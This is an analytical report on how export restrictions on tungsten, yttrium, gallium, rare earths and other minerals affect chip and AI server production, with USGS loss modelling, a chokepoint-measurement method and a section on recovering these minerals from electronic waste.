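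China's measure against Japan is the most arbitrary. It singles out one country, its clause on military strength is open-ended, and it came with a political demand. On paper, the measure is not far from a ban confined to Japan's armed forces and their suppliers, which would be much easier to defend. The objection is to the military-strength clause and the political demand.

The rare-earth licensing requirement is too broad and too unpredictable. Whether it is also discriminatory depends largely on how the ministry issues general licences. The requirement formally covers every country, but it would treat them unequally if American users got general licences and equally compliant Indian or Japanese users did not. The ministry has not published the figures that would show whether this is happening.

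The American chip controls have a more credible military purpose than the rare-earth licences, but they discriminate openly. Since 2025, Washington has also traded parts of them for commercial and diplomatic gains. Anyone who calls the rare-earth licences coercive mainly because of their timing needs to explain how the H20 decisions differ.

India's request is by far the smallest of the four and involves no coercion. Legally, however, it looks the most like the export quotas over which China lost a WTO case in 2014, since its purpose was to keep raw material at home for domestic manufacturers. India could claim a critical shortage under Article XI, but its carmakers lacked finished magnets in 2025, and India had almost no factories that could have made them from IREL's neodymium.

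## How a mineral restriction reaches chips and AI servers

An AI server is a computer built around several processors that do the arithmetic for AI models, with fast memory beside them and optical links to thousands of similar machines. Restricted minerals make up a tiny part of its weight and price. How quickly a restriction hurts depends on where companies use the mineral. Chipmakers need more of the materials that go into chips for every batch, so production stops soon after stocks run out. Coatings and motors in chipmaking machines last for months or years, and data centre operators can often buy a different part.

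Silicon is not the scarce input. China produces most of the world's silicon metal, but Norway, Brazil and the United States also refine it. Japanese companies make about half of all wafers, the polished silicon discs on which factories build chips. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, put the expected loss to the US economy from disrupted trade in silicon metal at about zero.

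### Tungsten and polishing powder in the chip

A chip has billions of transistors in the silicon and many layers of metal wiring above them. To connect the two, the chipmaker etches narrow holes through an insulating layer, lines them with a thin barrier, heats the wafer in a chamber, and then adds hydrogen and tungsten hexafluoride gas. The gases react on the hot surface and leave solid tungsten in the holes, while pumps remove the by-product, hydrogen fluoride. Most of the wiring higher up is copper, but copper would damage the transistors if it reached them, so chipmakers usually fill the lowest holes, called contacts, with tungsten.

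Memory chips need even more tungsten. Flash memory in solid-state drives stacks its cells in hundreds of layers, and a 200-layer design typically needs around 200 rounds of tungsten deposition, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026). The high-bandwidth memory next to an AI processor also contains tungsten.

Huxiu's *日本停产六氟化钨反转？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, estimates how much tungsten hexafluoride gas the largest buyers need in 2026. Samsung needs 920 to 1,000 tonnes, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, needs about the same. SK Hynix needs about 700 tonnes and Micron about 500. The world produces only 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year.

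The cost is minor for TSMC. In June 2026, suppliers were charging up to 3.6 million yuan a tonne on long-term contracts for the purest grade. Buying 1,000 tonnes a year at that price would cost TSMC about $530 million. TSMC (2026) forecast revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion for the third quarter. At that rate of revenue, the gas would cost about 0.3% of what the company takes in. TSMC would remain very profitable even if it paid several times as much, but it needs the gas to make the chips.

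Molybdenum can replace some of the tungsten. Samsung has used it in flash memory since 2024, and SK Hynix announced in June 2026 that it would do the same in its 375-layer chips. Huxiu expects this use to take about 30 tonnes of molybdenum in 2027, which it puts at less than 0.4% of demand for tungsten hexafluoride. That comparison by weight somewhat understates the substitution, because molybdenum is about half as dense as tungsten and more than a third of the gas's weight is fluorine. An equal volume of tungsten would require about 90 tonnes of the gas, which is still only about 1% of demand. Huxiu says high-bandwidth memory and advanced processors cannot switch yet.

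Chipmakers also polish the wafer flat repeatedly as they build up its layers. For some of these steps they use a slurry of cerium oxide, which removes glass-like insulation quickly but removes very little of the layer below. Cerium is cheap, and China has left it out of its export controls. Silica slurries can do some of the same polishing, but more slowly.

### Coatings and motors in chipmaking machines

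Etching machines carve patterns into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that often contains fluorine. The plasma also attacks the chamber walls, and a flake from them can ruin the chips it lands on. Toolmakers therefore coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide, a ceramic that fluorine erodes very slowly.

A coating 0.2 millimetres thick contains about a kilogram of yttrium oxide per square metre. Spraying wastes some material, but even at $100 a kilogram the oxide would be a trivial expense in a machine that costs millions of dollars. If a toolmaker can't get the oxide, it has to use a ceramic that wears faster, and its customers have to stop the machine more often to replace parts. Those customers also have to test the new coating for contamination, which can take many months.

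Richard Thurston, chief executive of Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Jackson, Lampert and colleagues that yttrium shortages would lengthen production times, raise costs and make equipment less efficient, but were unlikely to cause immediate shutdowns. He expected larger producers to have more trouble. Another industry source rated the shortage's severity "9 out of 10". The two judgements are compatible if the second source was describing how hard it was to buy yttrium.

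Chip factories also depend on neodymium magnets, some of which contain dysprosium. Lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers, use magnetic motors to position each wafer to within a few nanometres. Robots and vacuum pumps use magnets too. The magnets in a working machine last for years, so a dysprosium shortage would mainly delay new machines and spare parts. Motor makers can use less dysprosium by applying it only where the magnet needs it most, but a redesigned motor would need long testing before chipmakers trusted it.

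### Gallium, germanium, indium and magnets in the data centre

Power supplies convert the high voltage that enters a data centre into the roughly one volt that a processor needs. Gallium nitride transistors do some of this conversion with less waste heat than silicon ones. The gallium is in a layer about 5 micrometres thick on an ordinary silicon wafer. On a wafer 200 millimetres across, the layer contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, worth less than 50 cents at the average US import price for 2025. Growing the layer wastes several times that amount of gallium, but the cost is still negligible. If gallium ran out, server makers could go back to silicon transistors or use silicon carbide, but they would have to redesign the power supplies, which would use more electricity.

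AI processors in different racks exchange data as light. In many of these links, an indium phosphide laser produces the light and a germanium detector converts it back into an electrical signal. The glass core of the fibre between them also contains germanium, but an ordinary long-distance fibre holds only about 5 milligrams per kilometre. Manufacturers already sell fibre with a pure silica core, which needs no germanium, and they can make detectors from other materials.

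The laser is harder to replace. Copper cable works over a few metres, and gallium arsenide lasers cover somewhat longer distances, but the longest links in a large data centre need indium phosphide. China's controls cover this compound and two chemicals used to deposit it, but not indium metal, so a Japanese or American company can still buy the metal and make its own wafers.

Hard disks store much of the data that AI companies train on. Each has a strong neodymium magnet that helps swing the reading arm across the disk. The magnet weighs perhaps 10 to 20 grams and costs a dollar or two. It doesn't have to withstand much heat, so it needs little or no dysprosium. Flash memory could replace hard disks in data centres, but it costs much more per terabyte and uses a lot of tungsten. Cooling fans and pumps also contain magnets, but many can use cheap iron-based ones.

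Scandium barely matters to AI servers because it is mainly useful in radio parts for phones, Wi-Fi and base stations. *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten global chipmaking supply chains* (Tom's Hardware) lists TSMC and Samsung among the companies exposed to controls on scandium and dysprosium.

### Which restrictions could stop production

Companies seldom publish their stocks, but a few have described them. In AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026), TSMC's chief financial officer said the company had "safety stock inventory on hand" and bought from several regions, though he was talking about helium and hydrogen. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, said in October 2025 that it had enough rare-earth parts for the short term. After Chinese deliveries of tungsten powder stopped in February, the two Japanese makers of tungsten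 hexafluoride expected their stocks to last until May or June 2026, which suggests they held about four months' supply.

| Material and use | Amount or cost | Main supplier | Substitutes and time needed | If all Chinese exports stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten gas, chip wiring | At most about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue | China, for about half the gas and nearly all chip-grade powder | Molybdenum in a few steps; 18 to 24 months to qualify a new gas supplier | Could stop chip production |
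| Yttrium, chamber coatings | About 1 kg per square metre | China, for nearly all | Faster-wearing ceramics; many months | Slower production at first, possible stoppages later |
| Dysprosium, motors in chipmaking machines | Tiny share of a machine's price | China | Magnets with less dysprosium; probably a year or more | Delays to new machines and repairs |
| Indium phosphide, lasers | A small chip in each optical link | Japan and China | Copper over short distances; a year or more for a new wafer supplier | Delays to new data centres |
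| Gallium, power supplies | Under 1 g on a 200 mm wafer | China | Silicon or silicon carbide; probably about a year | Higher costs and electricity use |
| Germanium, fibre and detectors | About 5 mg per km of fibre | China | Pure silica fibre, other detectors; months to a year | Higher costs |
| Neodymium magnets, hard disks | 10 to 20 g per drive | China, with Japanese magnet makers | Flash memory, available now | Higher costs |
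| Cerium, polishing | $1.71 per kg of oxide | China, with some American and Australian supply | Silica for some steps; months | Little effect |

The times in the table are rough, except the one for tungsten hexafluoride, which comes from TrendForce. Tungsten is the only material on the list whose loss could stop advanced chip production within months. Yttrium comes next because factories short of it could keep running for a while with worn or inferior parts. An indium phosphide shortage could leave finished processors without optical links, which would hurt an AI company almost as much as a shortage of processors.

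### Measured effects since 2023

China's controls have pushed up prices outside the country much more than at home. By late 2025, gallium and germanium cost at least twice as much in Europe as in China. PC Gamer (2025), citing Bloomberg's figures, reported that yttrium oxide rose from $8 to $126 a kilogram during that year, while Chinese buyers were still paying less than $10. A gap that wide means the metal is available in China but exporters cannot get it out.

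Tungsten is different because it is scarce inside China too. According to Argus, a commodity price reporting company, ageing mines and low investment there have caused a shortage that affects Chinese buyers as severely as those abroad. By December 2025, the price outside China of ammonium paratungstate, the main traded tungsten salt, had already passed $1,200 per 10 kilograms of tungsten oxide content, according to Edison, an investment research firm. Export controls are only part of the reason. *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) also cites the rapid growth of memory factories in South Korea, the United States and China.

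Export volumes have fallen most for yttrium. Assembly Magazine compared Chinese customs data for the eight months before and after the April 2025 controls, and TrendForce (2026) cited Nikkei's figures for Japan. The figures for Chinese exports of finished tungsten gas come from SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026). Some of the earlier levels in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

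| Trade flow | Earlier level | Later level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium products, China to the United States, eight months | 333 tonnes | 17 tonnes | −95% |
| Yttrium oxide imports into Japan, first half of 2024 and of 2026 | About 785 tonnes | 204 tonnes | −74% |
| Dysprosium imports into Japan, first half of 2024 and of 2026 | About 72 tonnes | 13 tonnes | −82% |
| Tungsten hexafluoride exports from China, January–February 2025 and 2026 | About 105 tonnes | 64 tonnes | −39% |

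Japan imported no dysprosium in four of the first six months of 2026. Dysprosium's price in Europe has risen to seven times what it was before April 2025.

Yttrium remained in short supply despite the truce between Washington and Beijing. Taipei Times (2026) reported that shipments of yttrium and scandium still rarely reached the United States in early 2026. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* puts exports at 20 tons in February 2026, down from more than 66 in January 2025. It also describes rationing among makers of aircraft engines, who use yttrium to keep hot parts from melting. David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue told S&P Global that he expected bottlenecks in heavy rare earths outside China through 2026 and 2027.

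Some American chipmakers asked their government for help. A US official told Reuters, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, "Our thesis is that it is precisely the semi industry being targeted." Aircraft engine makers were short of the same material, which suggests a wider restriction, though the official may be right.

The clearest documented shortages are among the companies that supply chip factories. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese company that had planned to make rare-earth materials for chip equipment from Chinese yttrium, could not get enough yttrium to export as it wished, according to Skillings, a mining trade publication. AGC, which supplies coatings for chipmaking machines, had reported no major disruption but was looking at materials from outside China. In January 2026, AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, told investors that its quarterly revenue would fall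 short because it had received fewer Chinese export permits than expected. No chipmaker appears to have stopped a production line for lack of a Chinese mineral, whereas Ford and Suzuki had to stop car production in 2025.

### The tungsten gas scare of 2026

The closest thing to a stoppage was a false report of one. Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka Kogyo and Central Glass, make about a quarter of the world's tungsten hexafluoride, almost entirely from Chinese tungsten. China exported no high-purity tungsten powder to Japan from February to April 2026, after the January measure against Japan. *Targeted cut* (Heinlein, 2026) reports that South Korean buyers continued to receive tungsten, so this was not a general shortage. Heinlein adds that the Trump administration asked Beijing in June to restore the exports to Japan, and Beijing quickly refused.

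In April the two companies warned South Korean chipmakers that deliveries might fail, and by June TrendForce and others were reporting that both would permanently stop production in July. Heinlein repeated this as fact. Huxiu traced the story to a South Korean trade publication, which had reported only that the suppliers were preparing to cut output in the second half of the year. English-language and then Chinese websites strengthened the claim each time they repeated it. At a results briefing on June 8, Kanto Denka had said it could still buy raw material, including recycled tungsten and supplies from other countries, and would not have to stop production.

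The correction is more credible because the author of Huxiu's commentary is openly pleased about China's power over the supply chain and so had a motive to believe in the shutdown. Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, also found in July that the gas remained available. Later that month TSMC said it expected no effect from the shortage at Central Glass because it had several suppliers, according to ifeng's *日本半导体大厂受中国制裁停产重要材料* (2026). TSMC had just forecast a 12% rise in quarterly revenue.

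Prices rose sharply, though the widely repeated figure of 204% exaggerates the increase. That figure is the rise in the gas's average price in Chinese customs data between March and April 2026, but the April average was only 28% higher than a year earlier. China exports so little of the gas that one unusual month can distort the average. Market quotations are better evidence, and they show the ordinary grade at more than three times its price a year earlier and the purer grade for advanced chips at nearly three times its price in early April.

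The measure against Japan may leave chipmakers more dependent on China. Peric, a Chinese gas maker whose customers already include TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix, can produce 2,000 tonnes a year and plans to add 1,000 in 2027. Chinese producers charge 60% to 70% of Japanese prices, according to Huxiu. A chipmaker that replaces Japanese gas with Chinese gas solves its immediate problem but then relies on China for both the tungsten and the finished gas.

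### A model of lost output

The US Geological Survey estimates what such disruptions would cost the American economy. Nassar and colleagues used 2023 data to examine more than 1,200 scenarios covering 84 minerals or mineral products. In each scenario, one country stops all exports of one mineral to the United States for a year, and other countries cannot re-export that country's supply to the United States.

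They first calculate how much of the mineral is missing and how its price changes. Suppose the United States buys 20 tonnes of a metal from the country that stops exporting, and the rest of the world produces 80 tonnes. The halt removes 20 of the 100 tonnes in that market. If other producers can replace 5 tonnes by using idle capacity, the final shortage is 15%.

The price then has to rise until buyers want 15% less. How far it rises depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of −0.3, a price rise of 10% reduces purchases by about 3%. A 15% reduction therefore multiplies the price by 0.85 to the power of 1/(−0.3), or about 1.72, a rise of 72%. For most minerals, the authors estimated the elasticity from past prices and quantities. They assume that American users lose the same share of their supply as everyone else in the market.

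The last step traces the shortage through a table of what 402 American industries buy from one another. Each industry that uses the mineral needs a fixed amount per dollar of output. The model computes the pattern of production that changes the economy as little as possible without using more of the mineral than is available. Industries that produce a lot of value per gram tend to keep more of the mineral, while others cut back. The loss is the fall in value added, which is what industries earn above the cost of their purchased inputs. It includes the higher price they pay for the mineral.

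Finally, Nassar and colleagues multiply each loss by its probability. If South Africa stopped exporting rhodium, it would cost the United States more than $64 billion, but they put the chance at 3.9%, so it adds just under $2.5 billion to the expected loss. They set the probability at 100% for 17 minerals that China had already restricted.

| Mineral | US loss from a one-year Chinese halt | Industries that bear much of the loss |
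|---|---|---|
| Samarium | $4,498 million | Missiles, navigation instruments |
| Dysprosium | $1,624 million | Audio and video equipment |
| Gallium | $1,418 million | Chips |
| Germanium | $805 million | Chips, navigation instruments |
| Tungsten | $539 million | Buyers of tungsten, mainly through higher prices |
| Neodymium | $383 million | Audio and video equipment |
| Yttrium | $295 million | Lamps |
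| Indium | $92 million | Not singled out |
| Cerium | $23 million | Not singled out |

The estimates are useful for ranking minerals but much less useful for predicting effects on AI hardware. In the model, the largest share of the yttrium loss falls on lamp makers, who use it in phosphors, whereas the companies that complained in 2025 and 2026 made aircraft engines and chips. American chip companies bear much of the gallium loss, but gallium chips are mostly used in radios, radar, lasers and power supplies, while AI processors are made of silicon.

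The model also counts only American minerals and American output, which is probably its most serious limitation for AI. TSMC makes most of its processors in Taiwan. If it ran out of tungsten hexafluoride there, American AI companies would have no chips to put in their servers, but the scenario for US tungsten imports would not include that loss.

The estimates have also changed a lot between studies. USGS's earlier *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* estimated a loss of $3.1 billion for gallium, with a range from $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion, and $0.4 billion for germanium. If China stopped exporting both at once, the estimated loss was $3.4 billion. USGS said chipmaking would account for more than 40% of the loss. The new estimate for gallium is less than half the old one, while the estimate for germanium has doubled. The figures are not directly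 comparable, because the older study assumed a halt in all of China's net exports and the newer one divides up the affected industries differently.

### Why the loss exceeds the value of the metal

American companies use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, worth about $12 million at the 2025 import price. The modelled loss of $1.4 billion is more than a hundred times that amount and nearly three times the value of the world's primary gallium output.

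A factory that lacks a small ingredient loses the entire product. Suppose a chip plant adds $500 million of value a year and uses $1 million of a metal. If a tenth of the metal is missing and the plant can't make the rest go further, it produces a tenth fewer chips. A $100,000 shortage of metal then costs it $50 million of value added. The buyer of those chips may face further losses if a server worth several hundred thousand dollars has to wait for one part.

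In an ordinary shortage, the factory can usually outbid other buyers, contrary to the assumption behind this reasoning. The world makes 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tungsten hexafluoride a year, which contain a little over 5,000 tonnes of tungsten, compared with mine production of roughly 80,000 tonnes. Makers of drills and cutting tools use far more, and most can't pay what a chipmaker can. According to TrendForce, Mitsubishi Materials more than tripled its prices for tungsten carbide products on June orders. Such increases push some customers to use less tungsten, which leaves more for chips. However, paying more doesn't secure a Chinese export licence, and tungsten diverted from a drill factory still has to be purified.

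Companies have also found ways around the restrictions. After China banned antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, American buyers imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in about five months, more than in nearly three previous years combined, Reuters reported in July 2025. Neither country mines much antimony, so much of it was probably Chinese. Nassar and colleagues exclude this kind of rerouting from their scenarios and assume a complete halt even where China requires only a licence, so for most minerals the real loss should be smaller than their figure.

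Rerouting works best for ordinary grades that traders can resell with few questions asked. The gas for advanced chips must be at least 99.9999% pure, and chipmakers want to know which plant made it. A smuggler might be able to supply tungsten powder to a gas maker, but couldn't easily sell a cylinder of gas to TSMC. Yttrium smuggling also appears to have been limited. Exports to the United States fell by 95%, and the price outside China rose almost sixteenfold. Large smuggled shipments would have narrowed the gap between that price and the Chinese one.

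Stockpiles mainly delay the effects of a shortage, which is why short disruptions have done so little damage to chipmakers. But a chipmaker with four months of gas and no second supplier would still have to wait more than a year for a replacement.

### How the search for chokepoints could work

In Atlanta, the four governments promised to find chokepoints in chip and AI supply before they cause disruptions, as Jha reported, but they did not explain how. One workable method is to list the parts of a finished AI server, then the materials and machines behind each part, down to the refinery and the mine. At each step, officials would identify the suppliers and check how evenly they share the market.

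The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If three countries have 90%, 5% and 5% of a market, the index is 8,100 + 25 + 25, or 8,150. A single supplier gives the maximum of 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring makes the largest supplier count most, which is sensible when the danger is that this supplier might stop selling.

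For tungsten hexafluoride, the result depends heavily on where the officials look. China has about half of the world's capacity and Japan about a quarter. The calculation below counts the remaining quarter as South Korean, which is roughly right.

| What the shares measure | China | Japan | South Korea | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where companies make the gas | 50% | 25% | 25% | 3,750 |
| Where the tungsten comes from, if all of them use Chinese powder | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |
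| The same, if South Korean companies switch to South Korean ore | 75% | 0% | 25% | 6,250 |

In the first row, the gas looks no worse than many other industrial products. The second row is much closer to what happened in 2026, when the Japanese and Chinese suppliers turned out to depend on the same Chinese tungsten. The third row shows how the calculation can test a remedy. South Korea's Sangdong mine completed its first phase in March 2026, but a processor would still have to turn its ore into chip-grade powder.

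An index based on countries also doesn't measure dependence on a single factory. In August 2025, a fire killed a worker at Kanto Denka's plant in Shibukawa, Japan. The plant makes nitrogen trifluoride, a gas for cleaning chipmaking chambers, and the company produced 90% of Japan's supply, according to TrendForce. If Japan's production had been spread across twenty small plants, its share of the world market and the index would have been the same, but a single fire could have disrupted much less of the supply.

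That fire also shows why a high concentration doesn't always lead to a stoppage. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the flash memory maker Kioxia expected no immediate effect because it had stocks and could buy from other suppliers. In its search, the Quad should therefore compare how long stocks would last with how long qualifying another supplier would take. A chipmaker that has four months of stock and needs 18 months to qualify a replacement would be without gas for 14 months. If it has already approved a second supplier with spare capacity, the gap may be zero. By this test, TSMC was much safer in 2026 than the index alone would indicate.

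The index also doesn't account for who the dominant supplier is or how much harm it could do. Japanese companies make around 90% of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires, so a ranking based on the index alone would put Japan, a Quad member, near the top. Cerium and yttrium both come mainly from China, but a chipmaker can do without Chinese cerium. Officials could multiply the length of the supply gap in weeks by the weekly output at risk and by the probability of a restriction, much as Nassar and colleagues do. Officials would also need to include factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which the American model leaves out.

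Getting the data would be the hardest part. Companies treat their inventories, second suppliers and purity requirements as commercial secrets, and a published list of chokepoints would help any government that wanted to apply pressure. The companies that know most about AI hardware are largely outside the Quad, since TSMC is Taiwanese, Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. When the US Department of Commerce asked chip companies in 2021 to volunteer details of their inventories, orders and customers, TSMC responded but withheld information about individual customers.

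## Recovering minerals from electronic waste

日本時事新聞 judged critical minerals the most concrete economic item in the Atlanta release. All of the ministers' promises on minerals concerned recycling. In the May framework behind those promises, the Quad (2026) planned to encourage investment in recycling technology and collection networks. The four governments also wanted the recycling done in their own and "like-minded" countries, so that their scrap would not end up in Chinese refineries.

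Electronic waste is any discarded product with a plug or a battery, from a washing machine to a phone. It contains most of the minerals under Chinese export control, but in very small amounts.

### From a discarded device to refined metal

Households leave old devices such as laptops at shops or depots, and companies hand over equipment such as servers in bulk. Workers sort the devices by type, because refrigerators contain gases and some screens contain mercury. They then remove hazardous parts, including batteries, which can catch fire in a shredder. They could also remove circuit boards and magnets by hand, but labour is expensive in rich countries, so many plants send most of the device straight to the shredder.

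A shredder cuts electronic waste into pieces a few centimetres across. A magnet over the conveyor belt lifts out the steel, and a rapidly changing magnetic field throws aluminum and copper to one side. This works well for common metals but not for neodymium magnets, which shatter and stick to the steel. The steel goes to a furnace, where the neodymium ends up in the slag, the glassy waste that floats on molten metal.

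Circuit boards usually go to a copper smelter. At around 1,200°C the plastic burns, the copper melts, and the gold, silver and palladium dissolve in it. The refinery casts this copper into plates, hangs them in an acid bath and passes a current through the bath. Pure copper collects on a second set of plates, while the gold and silver drop to the bottom as a sludge for further refining. Some recyclers use chemical leaching instead. They dissolve the metals in crushed boards with acid or cyanide, then take each metal out of the solution.

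A magnet recycler has to remove the magnets from electronic waste before they reach a furnace. It can then expose them to hydrogen, which makes the alloy crumble into a powder that a magnet maker can press and bake again. This avoids refining, but the new magnet will have roughly the same composition as the old one. The other method is to dissolve the magnets in acid and separate the rare earths with solvents, as an ore refinery does. Magnets are easier to process than ore because they are about 30% rare earth, contain only a few of the seventeen rare earths and have no radioactive thorium. But the recycler still needs a separation plant.

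### Why gold comes back and gallium does not

A tonne of computer circuit boards contains roughly 200 grams of gold, whereas the ore at many gold mines contains only a gram or two per tonne. At $100 a gram, a price gold passed in 2025, the gold in those boards is worth about $20,000. The copper adds perhaps $2,000.

Gallium is far more thinly spread. To collect one kilogram, worth $580 at 2025 prices, a recycler would need all the gallium nitride chips from about 1,250 wafers, even if it lost nothing. Those chips amount to several million transistors, scattered among phone chargers and server power supplies. To collect a kilogram of germanium, a recycler would need 200,000 kilometres of optical fibre.

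Gallium and the rare earths are also harder to recover because of their chemistry. They bind to oxygen much more strongly than copper does, so in a copper smelter they end up in the slag instead of dissolving in the metal. A copper smelter can recover gold with little extra processing, but would need a separate process to recover gallium.

| Metal | Typical source in electronics | What happens in a copper smelter | Routinely recovered from e-waste? |
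|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Wiring and circuit boards | Melts and becomes the main product | Yes |
| Gold | Contacts on circuit boards | Dissolves in the copper | Yes |
| Gallium | Power transistors, radio chips | Mostly goes into the slag | No |
| Germanium | Fibre and light detectors | Splits between slag and dust | No |
| Neodymium | Magnets in drives and speakers | Goes into the slag | No |

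Recyclers recover gallium and germanium from factory waste. Companies that cut germanium lenses or gallium arsenide wafers have clean, concentrated offcuts in one place, which they send back for refining. Recycled material supplies around 30% of the germanium the world uses, and much of it comes from such offcuts. Recycling also supplies about a third of the world's tungsten, largely from worn drill bits and cutting tools. It can therefore help with the mineral whose shortage is most likely to stop chip production, but little of that scrap is electronic.

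Higher prices would make rare earths more worthwhile to recover, and the jump in Europe's dysprosium price already makes old motor magnets more attractive to recyclers. But a recycler that builds a plant based on today's European price could lose its market as soon as China approves more export licences.

### How much the world collects

The newest UN figures on electronic waste cover 2022 and come from *The Global E-waste Monitor 2024* (2024), a joint report by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and its training and research institute (UNITAR). The world generated 62 million tonnes of electronic waste that year, and governments could document formal collection and recycling for 22.3% of it. Recycling electronic waste met about 1% of demand for rare earths.

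Annual electronic waste grew by an average of 2.3 million tonnes a year from 2010 to 2022, while documented recycling grew by only 0.5 million, according to the monitor's executive summary. ITU and UNITAR expect waste to reach 82 million tonnes in 2030 and the recycled share to fall to 20%. Asia, where the Quad ministers want to build recovery facilities, generates almost half of the world's electronic waste and formally recycles about 12% of its own.

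The other 48 million tonnes in 2022 took three routes, for which *The Global E-waste Monitor 2024* estimates how much metal recyclers recovered.

| Route outside formal recycling | Waste, million tonnes | Metal recovered, million tonnes | Metal lost, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers and companies in countries with developed waste systems | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Mostly informal recyclers in poorer countries | 18 | 7 | 2 |
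| Household bins, then landfill or incineration | 14 | 0.08 | 7 |

Dealers and informal recyclers thus recover about three-quarters of the metal they handle. Most of that weight is iron and other common metals, so the 22.3% figure understates how much of these metals is recovered. This is not true of rare earths, because formal plants lose most of them too.

Collection rates also vary by type of device. They reach 34% for large equipment such as washing machines but only 22% for small computer and telecommunications equipment. People can keep an old phone in a drawer for years, and many hesitate to give away a device that holds personal data. Lamps have the lowest rate, at 5%, although some contain rare earths.

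More recent European data show slow progress. The EU collected 12.3 kilograms of electronic waste per person in 2024, according to Eurostat's *12.3 kg of e-waste per person collected in the EU* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU's growing tech demand fuels e-waste surge, but collection lags behind* (2026) reported that this was 0.7 kilograms more than in 2023, but that companies sold 32.4 kilograms of new equipment per person. Comparing collection with sales makes collection look worse than it is, because a solar panel sold in 2024 should not become waste for decades.

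Batteries have a much higher rate of documented treatment. UNITAR (2026) found that 57% of the 15.6 million tonnes of batteries discarded worldwide in 2024 had documented treatment in a compliant plant. Lead-acid car batteries probably explain much of the difference. Garages take the old battery when they fit a new one, and nearly all of its value is in one metal, lead, which is easy to melt.

### What a million disk drives would yield

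Disk drives are among the better sources of rare earths in a data centre because each contains a compact magnet of known composition. If a drive holds 10 grams of magnet, the low end of the usual range, and the magnet is 30% rare earth, a million drives contain 10 tonnes of magnets and 3 tonnes of rare earths.

If owners hand in 22% of the million drives, the rate for small computer equipment, recyclers receive 0.66 tonnes of rare earths. At a 90% recovery rate, that yields about 0.6 tonnes. World demand for the magnet rare earths is roughly 90,000 tonnes a year, or about 10 tonnes an hour, so the recovered metal would meet less than four minutes of demand.

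If one data-centre operator owned all the drives and returned every one, the yield would rise to 2.7 tonnes, four and a half times as much, with no improvement in the chemistry. Such an operator knows where its drives are and replaces them in large batches, so a recycler doesn't have to collect them from millions of homes.

The table extends the calculation to 250 million drives, about as many as manufacturers sold in 2021.

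| Drives reaching the end of their life | Share returned | Rare earths recovered | Share of yearly demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, ordinary collection | 22% | 0.6 tonnes | 0.0007% |
| 1 million, one data-centre operator | 100% | 2.7 tonnes | 0.003% |
| 250 million, ordinary collection | 22% | About 150 tonnes | 0.2% |
| 250 million, all returned | 100% | 675 tonnes | 0.75% |

Even collecting every disk drive would meet less than 1% of demand. The rows with 22% are also optimistic, because a plant can count a drive as recycled even if it melts the magnet with the steel.

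The 90% recovery rate is achievable at small scale. In 2025, Microsoft and the disk drive maker Western Digital reported results from a pilot with two recycling companies. They processed about 50,000 pounds (23 tonnes) of shredded drives, mounting frames and other parts without acid, and reported recovering around 90% of the rare earths. The pilot matters because operators often insist on shredding drives to protect the data. At 3 grams of rare earths per drive, though, a load that size would contain only about 100 kilograms.

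Electric cars will eventually be a much larger source, but most of them are still on the road. A car's motor can contain 1.5 kilograms of magnets, the same amount as 150 disk drives, and usually contains some dysprosium as well.

AI companies will discard a lot of equipment too, but estimates of the amount depend on what they count. In *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026), the Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the dumping of toxic waste, projects 8.6 million to 13.1 million tonnes a year by 2030. The best-known academic projection, which covers servers and processors, works out at about 0.2 million tonnes. The network's estimate also includes cooling, power and storage equipment, as well as phones and computers that people might replace early because of AI. The power and cooling equipment does exist and is heavy, but the early replacements are much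 more speculative. Neither category would yield many rare earths per tonne unless someone removed the magnets.

### The consent rule for shipments

Few countries discard enough magnets or circuit boards to keep a specialised plant busy, so recyclers need to ship scrap across borders. The 1989 Basel Convention, the main treaty on trade in hazardous waste, has required prior informed consent for all cross-border shipments of electronic waste since January 1, 2025. Before then, the requirement covered only hazardous electronic waste, as Basel Action Network's *Frequently Asked Questions About the New e-Waste Controls* (2024) explains.

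An exporter applies to its own government, which notifies the governments of the importing country and any transit countries. The shipment cannot leave until the importing country agrees in writing. The exporter also needs a contract with the receiving plant that specifies safe treatment. One notification can cover repeated shipments for up to a year, but a transit country has 60 days to answer, and an incomplete form can restart the wait. *The Global E-waste Monitor 2024* calls the procedure administratively burdensome and says companies have asked for reforms so that it does not delay harmless parts.

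The rule also covers components and shredded fractions, according to the Basel Convention's description of the amendments. A collector in Thailand therefore needs consent to sell magnets from old drives to a refinery in Japan. The collector would not need consent if it first refined the magnets into pure oxide, because it would then be exporting an ordinary product. This favours refining near where scrap is collected, but there may be too little scrap there to pay for a refinery.

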